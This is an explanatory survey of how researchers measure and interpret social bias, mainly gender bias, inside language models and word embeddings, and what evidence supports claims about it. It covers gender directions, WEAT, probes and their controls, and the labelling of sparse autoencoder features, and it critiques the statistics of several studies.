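# Evidence standards for claims about social bias found by interpreting neural network internals

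## What it means to say that a neural network encodes social bias

Large language models are neural networks that predict text. They learn from very large collections of human writing, and some of the patterns they pick up are stereotypes, such as that nurses are women and electricians are men. For about a decade, researchers have looked for such stereotypes inside language-processing networks as well as in the text they produce. They often report that a direction, a feature or an attention head "encodes" gender bias. "Encodes" may mean only that gender can be read from the network's internal numbers, or it may mean that this information affects the network's output. Researchers also don't agree on a single meaning of "bias".

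### How a language model computes the next word

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The nurse said that" is about four tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The list a layer computes for one token is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's activation for the final token, "that", to compute a probability for every token that might come next, including "she" and "he".

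Every layer reads from a running activation, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing model internals). Attention heads carry information between tokens, so a head at the token "that" can bring in information from "nurse". Neurons work on one token at a time. A neuron's value rises when the residual stream matches a certain pattern, and the neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that value. Because the components' outputs are added together, researchers can ask how much each one contributed to a preference for "she".

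A single neuron often stands for more than one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks can do this, provided that most of the properties are absent most of the time. They used very small networks and artificial data, and said it was unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks.

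*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a layer has room for only one number, h, but must record two properties of a text, a and b, each present (1) or absent (0). The network can store h = a − b, so that 1 means a, −1 means b, and 0 means neither. The scheme fails only when both are present, because h is then also 0. If each property appears independently in one text out of a hundred, both appear together in one out of ten thousand, and a readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variation in each property. The best linear readout recovers only half of that variation, however rare the properties are. Much work on bias uses linear readouts, so a poor score from one of them does not show that the network has failed to encode a property.

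A neuron can also respond to unrelated properties even when the network has no more properties to represent than neurons. If two properties are represented by directions at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the axes of the two neurons that carry them, both neurons respond to both properties.

### Directions, features and interventions

Because single neurons are awkward to work with, much of the research studies directions, which are vectors in activation space along which a property appears to vary. The simplest gender direction is the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man". Researchers usually average the differences over many such pairs, then measure how far an activation h extends along the resulting direction v by taking the dot product h·v.

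A probe is a simple classifier. A researcher collects one layer's activations on texts with known labels, such as sentences about women and sentences about men, and trains the probe to predict the label from those activations. High accuracy on new texts means that the label is recoverable from that layer.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

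x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation, each v is the vector of one feature, and each f(x) is that feature's strength on the current input. Most features have a strength of zero. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is strong and gives the feature a short label. Crowdworkers recruited by Marks and colleagues found features much easier to interpret than neurons in a small model, Pythia-70M. This is encouraging but does not prove that the features are the model's own units. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

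The other tools change the computation while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, giving h + αv, and the researcher checks whether the output shifts as expected. Ablation removes the contribution of a direction, head or neuron. To ablate a direction v of length one, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it, leaving h − (h·v)v. To ablate a head or neuron, the researcher sets its output to zero or to its average.

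Activation patching needs two inputs, for example "The nurse said that" and "The man said that". The researcher runs the model on both, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how much the odds of "he" as the next word change. A large change means the component carries part of the difference between the two sentences.

### Gender information and gender bias

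The nurse prompt comes from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which traced gender bias through the components of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. After this prompt, GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. If the prompt said "actress" instead, a strong preference for "she" would simply be correct English, because an actress is female by definition, while the meaning of "nurse" doesn't specify a gender.

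Linguists say that "actress" has lexical gender and "nurse" has social gender, which differs between periods and cultures. In *GKnow*, a benchmark that covers both kinds, Veloso and Schütze (2026) follow other work on language models in calling them factual and stereotypical gender. The distinction is not always clear. For example, they count first names such as Mary as factual, but acknowledge that guessing a person's gender from their name can be wrong.

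A language model needs factual information about gender, for several reasons given in *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025). A chatbot should keep to the pronouns that a user has given it. The first woman to win a Nobel Prize was Maria Skłodowska-Curie, and a model asked about her should get this right. A translator into German has to choose between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" for "the doctor". Any model that resolves pronouns must therefore represent gender somewhere, and a researcher who finds gender in its activations has found an ability that the model needs. Limisiewicz and colleagues want only to make the model spread its probability fairly over the pronouns after "The salesperson laughed because", while still strongly favouring "he" after "The king laughed because".

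Most nurses are women, so a language model that favours "she" after "nurse" may be reproducing its training text accurately. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) grant in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* that knowledge of social reality is not a problem in itself. Calling this preference a bias requires a standard for how the model ought to behave, and researchers often leave that standard unstated.

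*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. It found that 16% gave only a vague motivation or none, and that 32% showed no apparent normative concern, often focusing on system performance instead. The papers used "racial bias" to describe word vectors in which African American names lie nearer to unpleasant words, sentiment scores that change with the name in a sentence, and toxicity detectors that rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive. These may harm different people in different ways. About a fifth of the papers cited allocational harm, the unfair distribution of things like jobs and credit, as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

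Blodgett and colleagues hold that demeaning or stereotyped portrayal is harmful in itself, even when it doesn't affect the allocation of resources or opportunities. They ask authors to explain which behaviour harms whom, how and why. Their survey ends in May 2020, before researchers began using SAEs on language models, so the percentages describe older research.

The definition of bias can decide the result. Vig and colleagues treat equal odds of "he" and "she" as the unbiased case, so a model that writes "he" after every profession is far from unbiased on every prompt by their measure. The same model scores zero on the polarisation score used by Bouchouchi and colleagues, which measures how much professions differ from one another around their common average. They chose this score deliberately because some models default to masculine or feminine forms regardless of profession, and they compute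 the average separately. A reader who sees only the words "gender bias" in the two abstracts could not guess that the measures disagree so completely.

### What "encodes" can mean

The verb "encodes" is no clearer than the noun "bias". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean when they say that an internal state represents something. In the loosest sense, a state represents anything it statistically depends on, as a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. A stricter sense requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a form that the rest of the system could use. The strictest requires the system to actually use it. Harding's 2023 criteria, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises, require both information and use, and add that the state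 must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

Other authors sort claims by the evidence behind them. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) separate observed associations, the effects of interventions, and statements about what would have happened on a particular input if something inside the network had been different. Evidence for one kind of claim is not enough to support the next, and they find that researchers often describe plain associations in causal language. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of evidence, from a decoder that performs better than chance to an explanation that correctly predicts behaviour it was not fitted to.

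Those schemes are general, and with social bias it also matters whether the information goes beyond what words mean, whether a component is used only for the stereotype, and whether anyone is worse off as a result. The five claims in the table separate these questions. They are a reading aid, not an established taxonomy, and the example sentences are invented.

| Claim | What it asserts | Example |
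|---|---|---|
| Presence | The attribute is readable from the activations | "A probe at layer 10 tells 'actress' from 'actor'." |
| Association | The representation links the attribute to something that does not entail it | "At layer 10, 'nurse' lies towards the female end of the gender direction and 'electrician' towards the male end." |
| Use | The model relies on that representation when it produces its output | "Ablating the direction makes 'she' less likely after 'The nurse said that'." |
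| Selectivity | The component serves the bias and not the legitimate handling of the attribute | "The same ablation leaves 'she' just as likely after 'The actress said that'." |
| Outcome | People fare differently when the model does a real task | "The model shortlists fewer women than equally qualified men." |

Any competent model must encode gender to distinguish "actress" from "actor". A probe that separates these two words therefore does not show whether the model also associates "nurse" with a gender.

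An association also does not establish that the network uses it, because later layers may never read the direction along which "nurse" and "electrician" differ. Joshi and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which a linear probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. This can happen when an earlier layer computes something that affects both the activation under study and, by another route, the output.

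An ablation that makes "she" less likely after "nurse" may also make it less likely after "actress", where the word itself specifies the gender. Veloso and Schütze studied circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which are subsets of the model's components and connections that suffice for a task. A circuit they found with stereotypical prompts recovered the model's full performance on prompts in which a pronoun had already revealed the gender. A model may therefore use a component to make stereotyped predictions even if that component isn't specific to stereotypes.

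Even if a component were used only for the stereotype, finding it would not show whether the model leads to unequal outcomes for people. The pronoun a model predicts after a four-word fragment does not affect anyone's outcome. A model that screens job applications processes a whole CV, where names, hobbies and career breaks can all hint at gender, and its output may depend on quite different components. Conversely, an unequal shortlist shows that applicants fare differently but does not identify which part of the model is responsible.

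### Why look inside at all

Some researchers, including Bouchouchi and colleagues, call bias in a model's internal representations intrinsic and bias in its outputs extrinsic. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025), a study of stereotype benchmarks, instead classes tests on token probabilities as intrinsic and reserves "extrinsic" for downstream applications. The odds of "she" after "The nurse said that" are therefore an extrinsic measure under the first definition and an intrinsic one under the second, so the definitions are worth checking before comparing studies that report how the two kinds of bias relate.

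The direct evidence for an outcome claim is extrinsic, which means it comes from giving the model the task and comparing how it treats people. One reason to examine the network's internals as well is to learn how to fix the bias. Vig and colleagues observed that output tests do not usually connect a behaviour to any part of the network, so they do not show what to change. Another reason is that a test covers only the prompts in it, and two models that treat matched applicants alike may still differ internally.

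Bouchouchi and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models from 2023 and 2024 to reduce gender bias. The bias in the models' outputs fell, but gender associations remained measurable in the activations, and an adversarial prompt brought the stereotypes back. However, that prompt told the model to describe a person as people would have in the 1950s, with the gender roles of the time. Compliance shows that the model retains information about the stereotype, but not that it would apply the stereotype to someone without being asked.

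## Association tests, gender directions and probes

The oldest evidence of bias inside language technology comes from reading representations without changing them. Researchers first did this with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur around it. The vector for "nurse" is the same in every sentence, whereas a language model computes a new activation for the word each time. Language models have largely replaced word embeddings, but researchers have applied the same arithmetic to activations, and most of the arguments about it have continued.

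### A gender direction from ten pairs of words

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a word embedding trained on Google News articles, which represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. They took ten pairs of words whose meanings differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences would be parallel if the words in each pair differed only in gender, but they were not, partly because some words have other senses ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences varied most. This direction, a vector g of length one, accounted for most of the variation among them. Sets of ten random vectors, averaged over 1,000 draws,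 had no such dominant direction.

The gender part of a word's vector w is its projection onto this gender direction:

w_g = (w·g)g

The sign of w·g shows which side the word lies on, and the size of w·g shows how far out. On the simpler direction from "he" to "she", the occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protégé. The occupations' positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with American crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. A second embedding, trained on web pages with a different algorithm, put the occupations in much the same order (rank correlation 0.81).

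Bolukbasi and colleagues scored a whole embedding by averaging the absolute cosine between the direction g and each word that ought to be neutral. The average for 327 occupations was 0.08, which they took as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But a random direction in 300 dimensions would score about 0.046 on average, so 0.08 is less than twice the chance level. The crowdworkers' ratings are better evidence that the direction is related to gender.

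The same direction also mixes gender information with gender stereotypes. Crowdworkers supplied 100 words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and 100 that are gendered only by stereotype, such as "sewing". Classifying each word by whether it lay nearer to "she" or to "he" was correct for 92% of the first list and 89% of the second. A word's position therefore can't be used to tell definitional gender from stereotype, and the researcher must decide beforehand which words ought to be neutral. Position is also an imperfect measure of gender itself. The word "male" lies on the female side of g, which Bolukbasi and colleagues speculated was due to phrases such as "male nurse".

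### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words by pressing keys, and they are faster when two categories that share a key are already linked in their minds. WEAT replaces reaction time with the cosine between word vectors. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the work in *Science* in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, dropping "necessarily" from the title.

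WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as two groups of occupations, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female words. The association of one target word w is

s(w, A, B) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

and the effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

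All the vectors in the following example are invented. The vector for "he" is (1, 0) and the vector for "she" is (0, 1). The set X contains "electrician" and "engineer", and the set Y contains "nurse" and "librarian".

| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| electrician | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| engineer | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| nurse | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
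| librarian | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

The average of s is 0.10 for X and −0.10 for Y, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.14, so d is 1.41. If every association were a tenth as large, the standard deviation would also shrink to a tenth and d would still be 1.41. If engineer matched electrician and librarian matched nurse, d would reach its maximum of 2. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two sets separate, and it can be large even when the associations are very weak.

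WEAT computes a p-value by reassigning the target words to the two sets in every possible way and counting how often the difference is larger than the real one. The four words in this example allow six assignments, two of which give a difference as large as the real one, so the result could easily be due to chance. The study's own gender tests used eight words in each set.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe, an embedding built from 840 billion tokens of web text. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Female words were closer to the arts than to mathematics (1.06) or science (1.24). European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41), and flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were (1.50). In people, the corresponding effect for career and family was 0.72. Caliskan-Islam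 and colleagues warned that the two numbers have entirely different meanings, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words. The larger effect size therefore does not mean that the embedding is more than twice as biased as the public.

"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" reported that the gender associations of 50 occupation words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those occupations in the United States. The scores therefore reflect accurate facts about employment as well as anything that might be called prejudice, and the formula has no term that separates the two.

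Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that WEAT can find an association where there is none. In embeddings like these, frequent words have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides the dot product by vector length. A word that has the same positive dot product with "he" and "she" is unbiased by their definition. But if "he" is more frequent in the training text, its longer vector lowers its cosine similarity with the word, so WEAT associates the word with "she". They add that this problem often goes unnoticed for gender because "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most collections of text. Sets of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be equally common.

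They also proved that with one word in each target set, the effect size is always +2 or −2, whatever the vectors are. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", and as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had a p-value of 0. However, two target words can be assigned to the two sets in only two ways, and p is 0 only because the formula doesn't count ties. The original gender tests had eight words in each target set, which allows 12,870 assignments, so the proof has little bearing on those tests.

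Longer word lists can also give unstable results. In *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods*, two versions of the mathematics-and-arts test on Icelandic embeddings gave effect sizes of 0.02 and 0.90, and only the larger was statistically significant. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises the field for using short word lists and leaving out neutral control words, which would show how large an association arises between unrelated words.

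Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing WEAT with the plain dot product of a word with a gender direction, without dividing by the word's length. By this measure, a common type of embedding did not on average make most words more gendered than they were in its training text, but it did amplify the gender of stereotyped words such as "nurse" and of words such as "queen". They therefore dispute the size of WEAT's numbers but agree that the associations exist. Researchers later used those numbers to predict bias in applications, a step that *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) calls "somewhat muddy".

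### Stereotypes outside the gender direction

Setting a word's position along g to zero would remove its bias if the bias were only that position. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for every word that isn't gendered by definition. Zhao and colleagues (2018) instead trained an embedding that concentrates gender in one coordinate, which users can drop. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined what remained in both embeddings.

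Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding, excluding words gendered by definition, and had a clustering algorithm split their debiased vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original gender for 92.5% of the words in Bolukbasi and colleagues' embedding and 85.6% in Zhao and colleagues', compared with 99.9% and 100% before debiasing and 50% by chance. Gonen and Goldberg then trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original gender of 88.9% of them in the Bolukbasi embedding and 96.5% in the Zhao embedding, compared with 98.3% and 98.7% respectively before debiasing.

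This is possible because the treatment hardly changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

The most female words in the clusters included "bra", "diets" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie", "teammates" and "training camp". An algorithm could separate many of these by topic, with sport on one side and clothes and bodies on the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender. Gonen and Goldberg's practical worry still holds, because software that ranks CVs could disadvantage women through topics too. But the experiments show only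 that a word's former gender association can be predicted from what is left in the treated embedding, which is a weaker claim than that the embedding "encodes gender".

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer another explanation for the clusters. Removing a direction guarantees neutrality only with respect to the word pairs that defined it. Neutral words that are now equally associated with "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with one of "policeman" and "policewoman" than the other.

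### How a probe works, and why 95% may mean little

Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was a probe for word vectors. To probe a language model for gender, a researcher takes one layer's activation h for each labelled sentence, either at a chosen token or averaged over all tokens. A linear probe converts it into a probability that the sentence is about a woman:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels, while the language model stays fixed. The weights w form a direction in activation space, so a probe is also a way to find a gender direction. Some researchers add a hidden layer to the probe, which lets it use patterns that no single direction captures.

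Suppose researchers test a gender probe on invented biographies of 500 nurses, 475 of them women, and 500 surgeons, 475 of them men. A probe that detects only profession, and labels every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man, would be right 95% of the time. It would be wrong about every male nurse and female surgeon, so researchers can expose it by testing on equal numbers of women and men in each profession, where its accuracy would fall to 50%.

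Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for gender may also use a correlated property, even if the gender information alone would give 100% accuracy. This can happen because common training methods tend to select the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

In an invented example, activations have two coordinates, gender (positive for women) and profession (positive for nurses). Female nurses are at (1, 1) and male surgeons at (−1, −1). Female surgeons are at (3, −1) and male nurses at (−3, 1), further out on the gender coordinate because writers often spell out a gender that readers don't expect. A boundary based on gender alone and one that weights gender and profession equally both classify everyone's gender correctly. The nearest points are at distance 1 from the first boundary, while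 every point is at distance 1.41 from the second. Training that favors the larger distance therefore finds a "gender direction" that is half profession. If a researcher deletes this direction from the activations, they will also damage the model's information about profession.

### Controls for probes

A high score may also come from the probe's own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes for parts of speech. For their control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

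selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The two are equally accurate, but the linear probe's accuracy owes much less to memorising. (Selectivity in this sense is a property of a probe. It has nothing to do with the selectivity claim, which is about whether a part of the model serves only the bias.)

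The same control works for stereotypes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a probe distinguishes sentences about stereotypically female jobs from sentences about stereotypically male ones with 95% accuracy. The researcher then flips a coin for each job, labels all its sentences "heads" or "tails", and trains a new probe, which scores 93%. Most of the original probe's accuracy may then come from memorising individual jobs. The researcher can also check for this by testing the original probe on jobs that were absent from its training data, for which it has no memorised labels.

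Low selectivity is not conclusive either. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that random labels can't be present in a representation. If an activation identifies a word, it also determines whatever label the researcher has given that word.

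Control tasks are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them with the same formula, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to control for a known confounder, position in the text. Its probes predict which activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B will succeed in a patching experiment. Activations from earlier in the text succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. In the biographies of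 nurses and surgeons, the equivalent would be to shuffle "woman" and "man" within each profession, so that a probe relying only on profession would do no better than its control.

Hewitt and Liang meant their method to complement the older check of training the same probe on random representations, such as the activations of an untrained network. A probe can often do well on these because even an untrained network turns different words into different vectors. Only the improvement over the probe's score on random representations can come from what the model learned. The corresponding check for a direction is to repeat the measurement with many random directions, as Bouchouchi and colleagues did with 200.

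### Probes for gender and race in recent models

Hai and Li (2026) used several of these controls in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, the most thorough recent study of bias probes. They probed six open models for gender, race, religion and age. The models were BERT, four sizes of GPT-2, and Qwen2.5-7B, the newest, from 2024. For each attribute they generated 340 pairs of sentences that differ only in a marker such as "man" or "woman". They kept each sentence context entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so that training on a context could not raise a probe's test score on it.

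All 24 combinations of model and attribute reached an AUC of 1.000. This shows that the models encode the attributes, but little else. Any model that distinguishes "man" from "woman" will get a perfect score, so the test can't show that one model is more biased than another.

Hai and Li then mixed in sentences without a marker and labelled them at random, so that only 30% of the sentences carried information about the group. The AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. These scores are close to the maximum possible, 0.755, so they are not evidence of weak encoding. The AUC compares two sentences at a time. The chance that both are unmarked is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probe is then right half the time. In the remaining 51% of comparisons, a perfect probe is always right. The maximum is therefore 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755, and under Hai and Li's assumptions no classifier can exceed it.

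Null results also need careful interpretation. With 300 sentences, a probe can't reliably detect even a strongly represented attribute if fewer than about 5% of the sentences contain a marker of it. Hai and Li recommend calling a null result in this case "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

False alarms are just as easy to produce. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on random noise. When they repeated the analysis with five different splits of the data and treated the results as independent, the test produced false detections in 22% to 37% of runs, although its nominal error rate was 5%. They corrected the test before using it on the models.

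In one experiment, they applied the probe trained on "man" and "woman" sentences to sentences with no gender marker, such as those about a nurse or an electrician, and checked whether its scores separated occupations that mostly employ women from those that mostly employ men. The AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across the six models and was highest for Qwen2.5-7B. The training data paired every job equally often with "man" and with "woman", so the probe could not have memorised a gender for any of them. This is good evidence for an association claim, and not only for presence, since a direction learned from explicit gender also orders jobs by their stereotype. However, the 160 sentences cover only 16 occupations, and the reported significance levels treat every sentence as independent.

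Hai and Li also trained a probe directly on the unmarked sentences. It separated the two groups of occupations perfectly in every model, and they conclude that the occupational stereotype is fully encoded. This result is weaker than it looks because the probe could have memorized which group each of the 16 jobs belongs to. They describe their folds as separating combinations of job and sentence frame, so a job in the test data can also occur in the training data in a different sentence. A coin-flip control would show how much of the score comes from memorization.

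### Comparing concepts without a test set

*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) returned to comparing directions, but for concepts instead of single words. Its method, BiasLens, takes a target concept such as "doctor" and two reference concepts such as "male" and "female".

For each concept, GPT-4o writes sentences that contain it, and a linear probe at every layer learns to tell the activations for these sentences from those for random web text. The weights of the probe, scaled to length one, become the concept's direction at that layer. BiasLens then gives the model a neutral prompt, such as "This is a description of the person", and at each layer adds the concept's direction to the activation until the probe is 99.9% confident that the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder converts the final layer's activation into feature strengths, once with these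 additions and once without. BiasLens normalises the two lists and subtracts one from the other, which gives a vector C for the concept. The bias score is

S = | cos(C_doctor, C_male) − cos(C_doctor, C_female) |

BiasLens steers the model only to obtain the vectors, and its score doesn't depend on the text the model writes. The score is the absolute value of WEAT's association s, with a single vector on each side, so a score of 0.1 doesn't show whether "doctor" leans male or female.

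The method uses sentences written by GPT-4o instead of a hand-written test set. If GPT-4o tends to write "he" in sentences about doctors, the probe for "doctor" will also pick up maleness, as we would expect from Kumar and colleagues' proof. The tested model's bias score would then partly reflect GPT-4o's bias. The concept vectors are also less specific than their names suggest. In a case study with the concept "food", steering raised the share of active features with a food-related label from zero to only 14.7%.

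Gao and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.85 with established bias metrics, but only some combinations of model and metric reach that level. For the difference in classification performance (F1 score) between groups, the correlation was 0.94 in two Gemma 2 models and 0.71 in Llama 3.1 8B. For another output metric, it was 0.89 in the larger Gemma model and −0.94 in Llama, where BiasLens ranked the cases in nearly the opposite order. All the correlations with output metrics are values that a ranking of six items can produce (0.943 is 33/35). If there were only six, swapping a few positions would change the correlation substantially. The study shows that researchers can compute an association score for almost any pair of concepts, but it gives much less reason to trust the score as a substitute for testing what a model does.

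### From readable to used

A model can use a property that a probe reads poorly and ignore one that it reads well, so a probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much the model relies on the property. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts that ended with a woman's or a man's name. The probe recovered the name's gender with an accuracy of at most 0.717, compared with 0.988 for a feature of the prompt's wording. The researchers suggest that the name contributes less to the model's later computation, but the difference in accuracy isn't enough to show this. Their probes also used activations averaged over the whole prompt, which dilutes information in one or two tokens at the end.

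*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to behaviour, because its probes use activations from the model's written reasoning to predict whether the model will choose a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped one or "unknown". Most of the probes were accurate, and the researchers conclude that the activations encode gender bias. A simpler explanation is that the activations already contain the answer the model is about to give, which a probe could read even if the activations did not represent gender. The probes were equally accurate in layers with little attention to stereotypes and layers with a lot, so their accuracy does not show where the stereotype enters the computation.

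A well-controlled probe can establish presence, one of the five claims. Establishing association requires a comparison in which the gender labels and the stereotype come from different sources, as when Hai and Li trained on "man" and "woman" and tested on jobs. WEAT and BiasLens are also meant to measure association, but their scores depend heavily on the choice of words or sentences. None of these methods can establish the claims about use, selectivity or outcome.

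## Single features labelled as gender or bias

Unlike a probe, which can find only the property its training labels describe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It may therefore find features that researchers had not thought to look for, such as one for sexism or female pronouns. Each feature is an unnamed direction, one of thousands or millions. Someone must decide what it represents, and any report of a "gender bias feature" depends on that decision.

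### How a feature gets its label

A researcher runs the model on a large collection of text and records how strongly the feature activates on each token. She then gives the passages with the strongest activation to another language model, which writes a short description, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms". People could write these descriptions by hand, but not for millions of features.

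A language model can also grade the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to do this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In simulation scoring, the grader predicts from the description alone how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection scoring, it predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens.

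All three methods compare the description with the feature's activity. None of them looks at what the feature does to the output, and an SAE has separate vectors for the two. In the design that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the strength of a feature on an activation x is

f(x) = max(0, e·x + c)

and the feature adds f(x)v to the SAE's version of the activation. The vector e and the constant c determine when the feature is active, and therefore which label it gets. Steering adds a multiple of the other vector, v. The effect on the output then depends on all the later layers, which play no part in the labelling.

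Templeton and colleagues ask for separate evidence that the concept is present in the text when the feature is active and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. To test the first claim, they had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. It judged the texts with the strongest activations highly consistent with the labels. They chose these four features for their straightforward meanings and did not present them as typical.

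*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits only the feature's very strong activations. It estimates from the published chart that these are less than 10% of the total, and that the typical text on which the feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge. A reader replied that weak activations affect the model's predictions less than strong ones, so they shouldn't count equally. Even so, a feature labelled "sexist beliefs" based on the 20 texts that activate it most strongly may mostly be active on something else.

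Some labels are wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B whose labels came from the OpenAI model o4-mini. One feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", apparently because it responded to the letters "coff". When they steered against this feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, with a label about climate change, was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

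Differences between labels also didn't always match differences between features. Five features in one layer had different coffee-related labels, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each label, but the feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five lists. They also found many accurate labels, including one for sadness and one for phrases like "would have", and steering with those features worked as expected. They picked their examples by hand, so the study shows that wrong labels are easy to find but doesn't measure how common they are.

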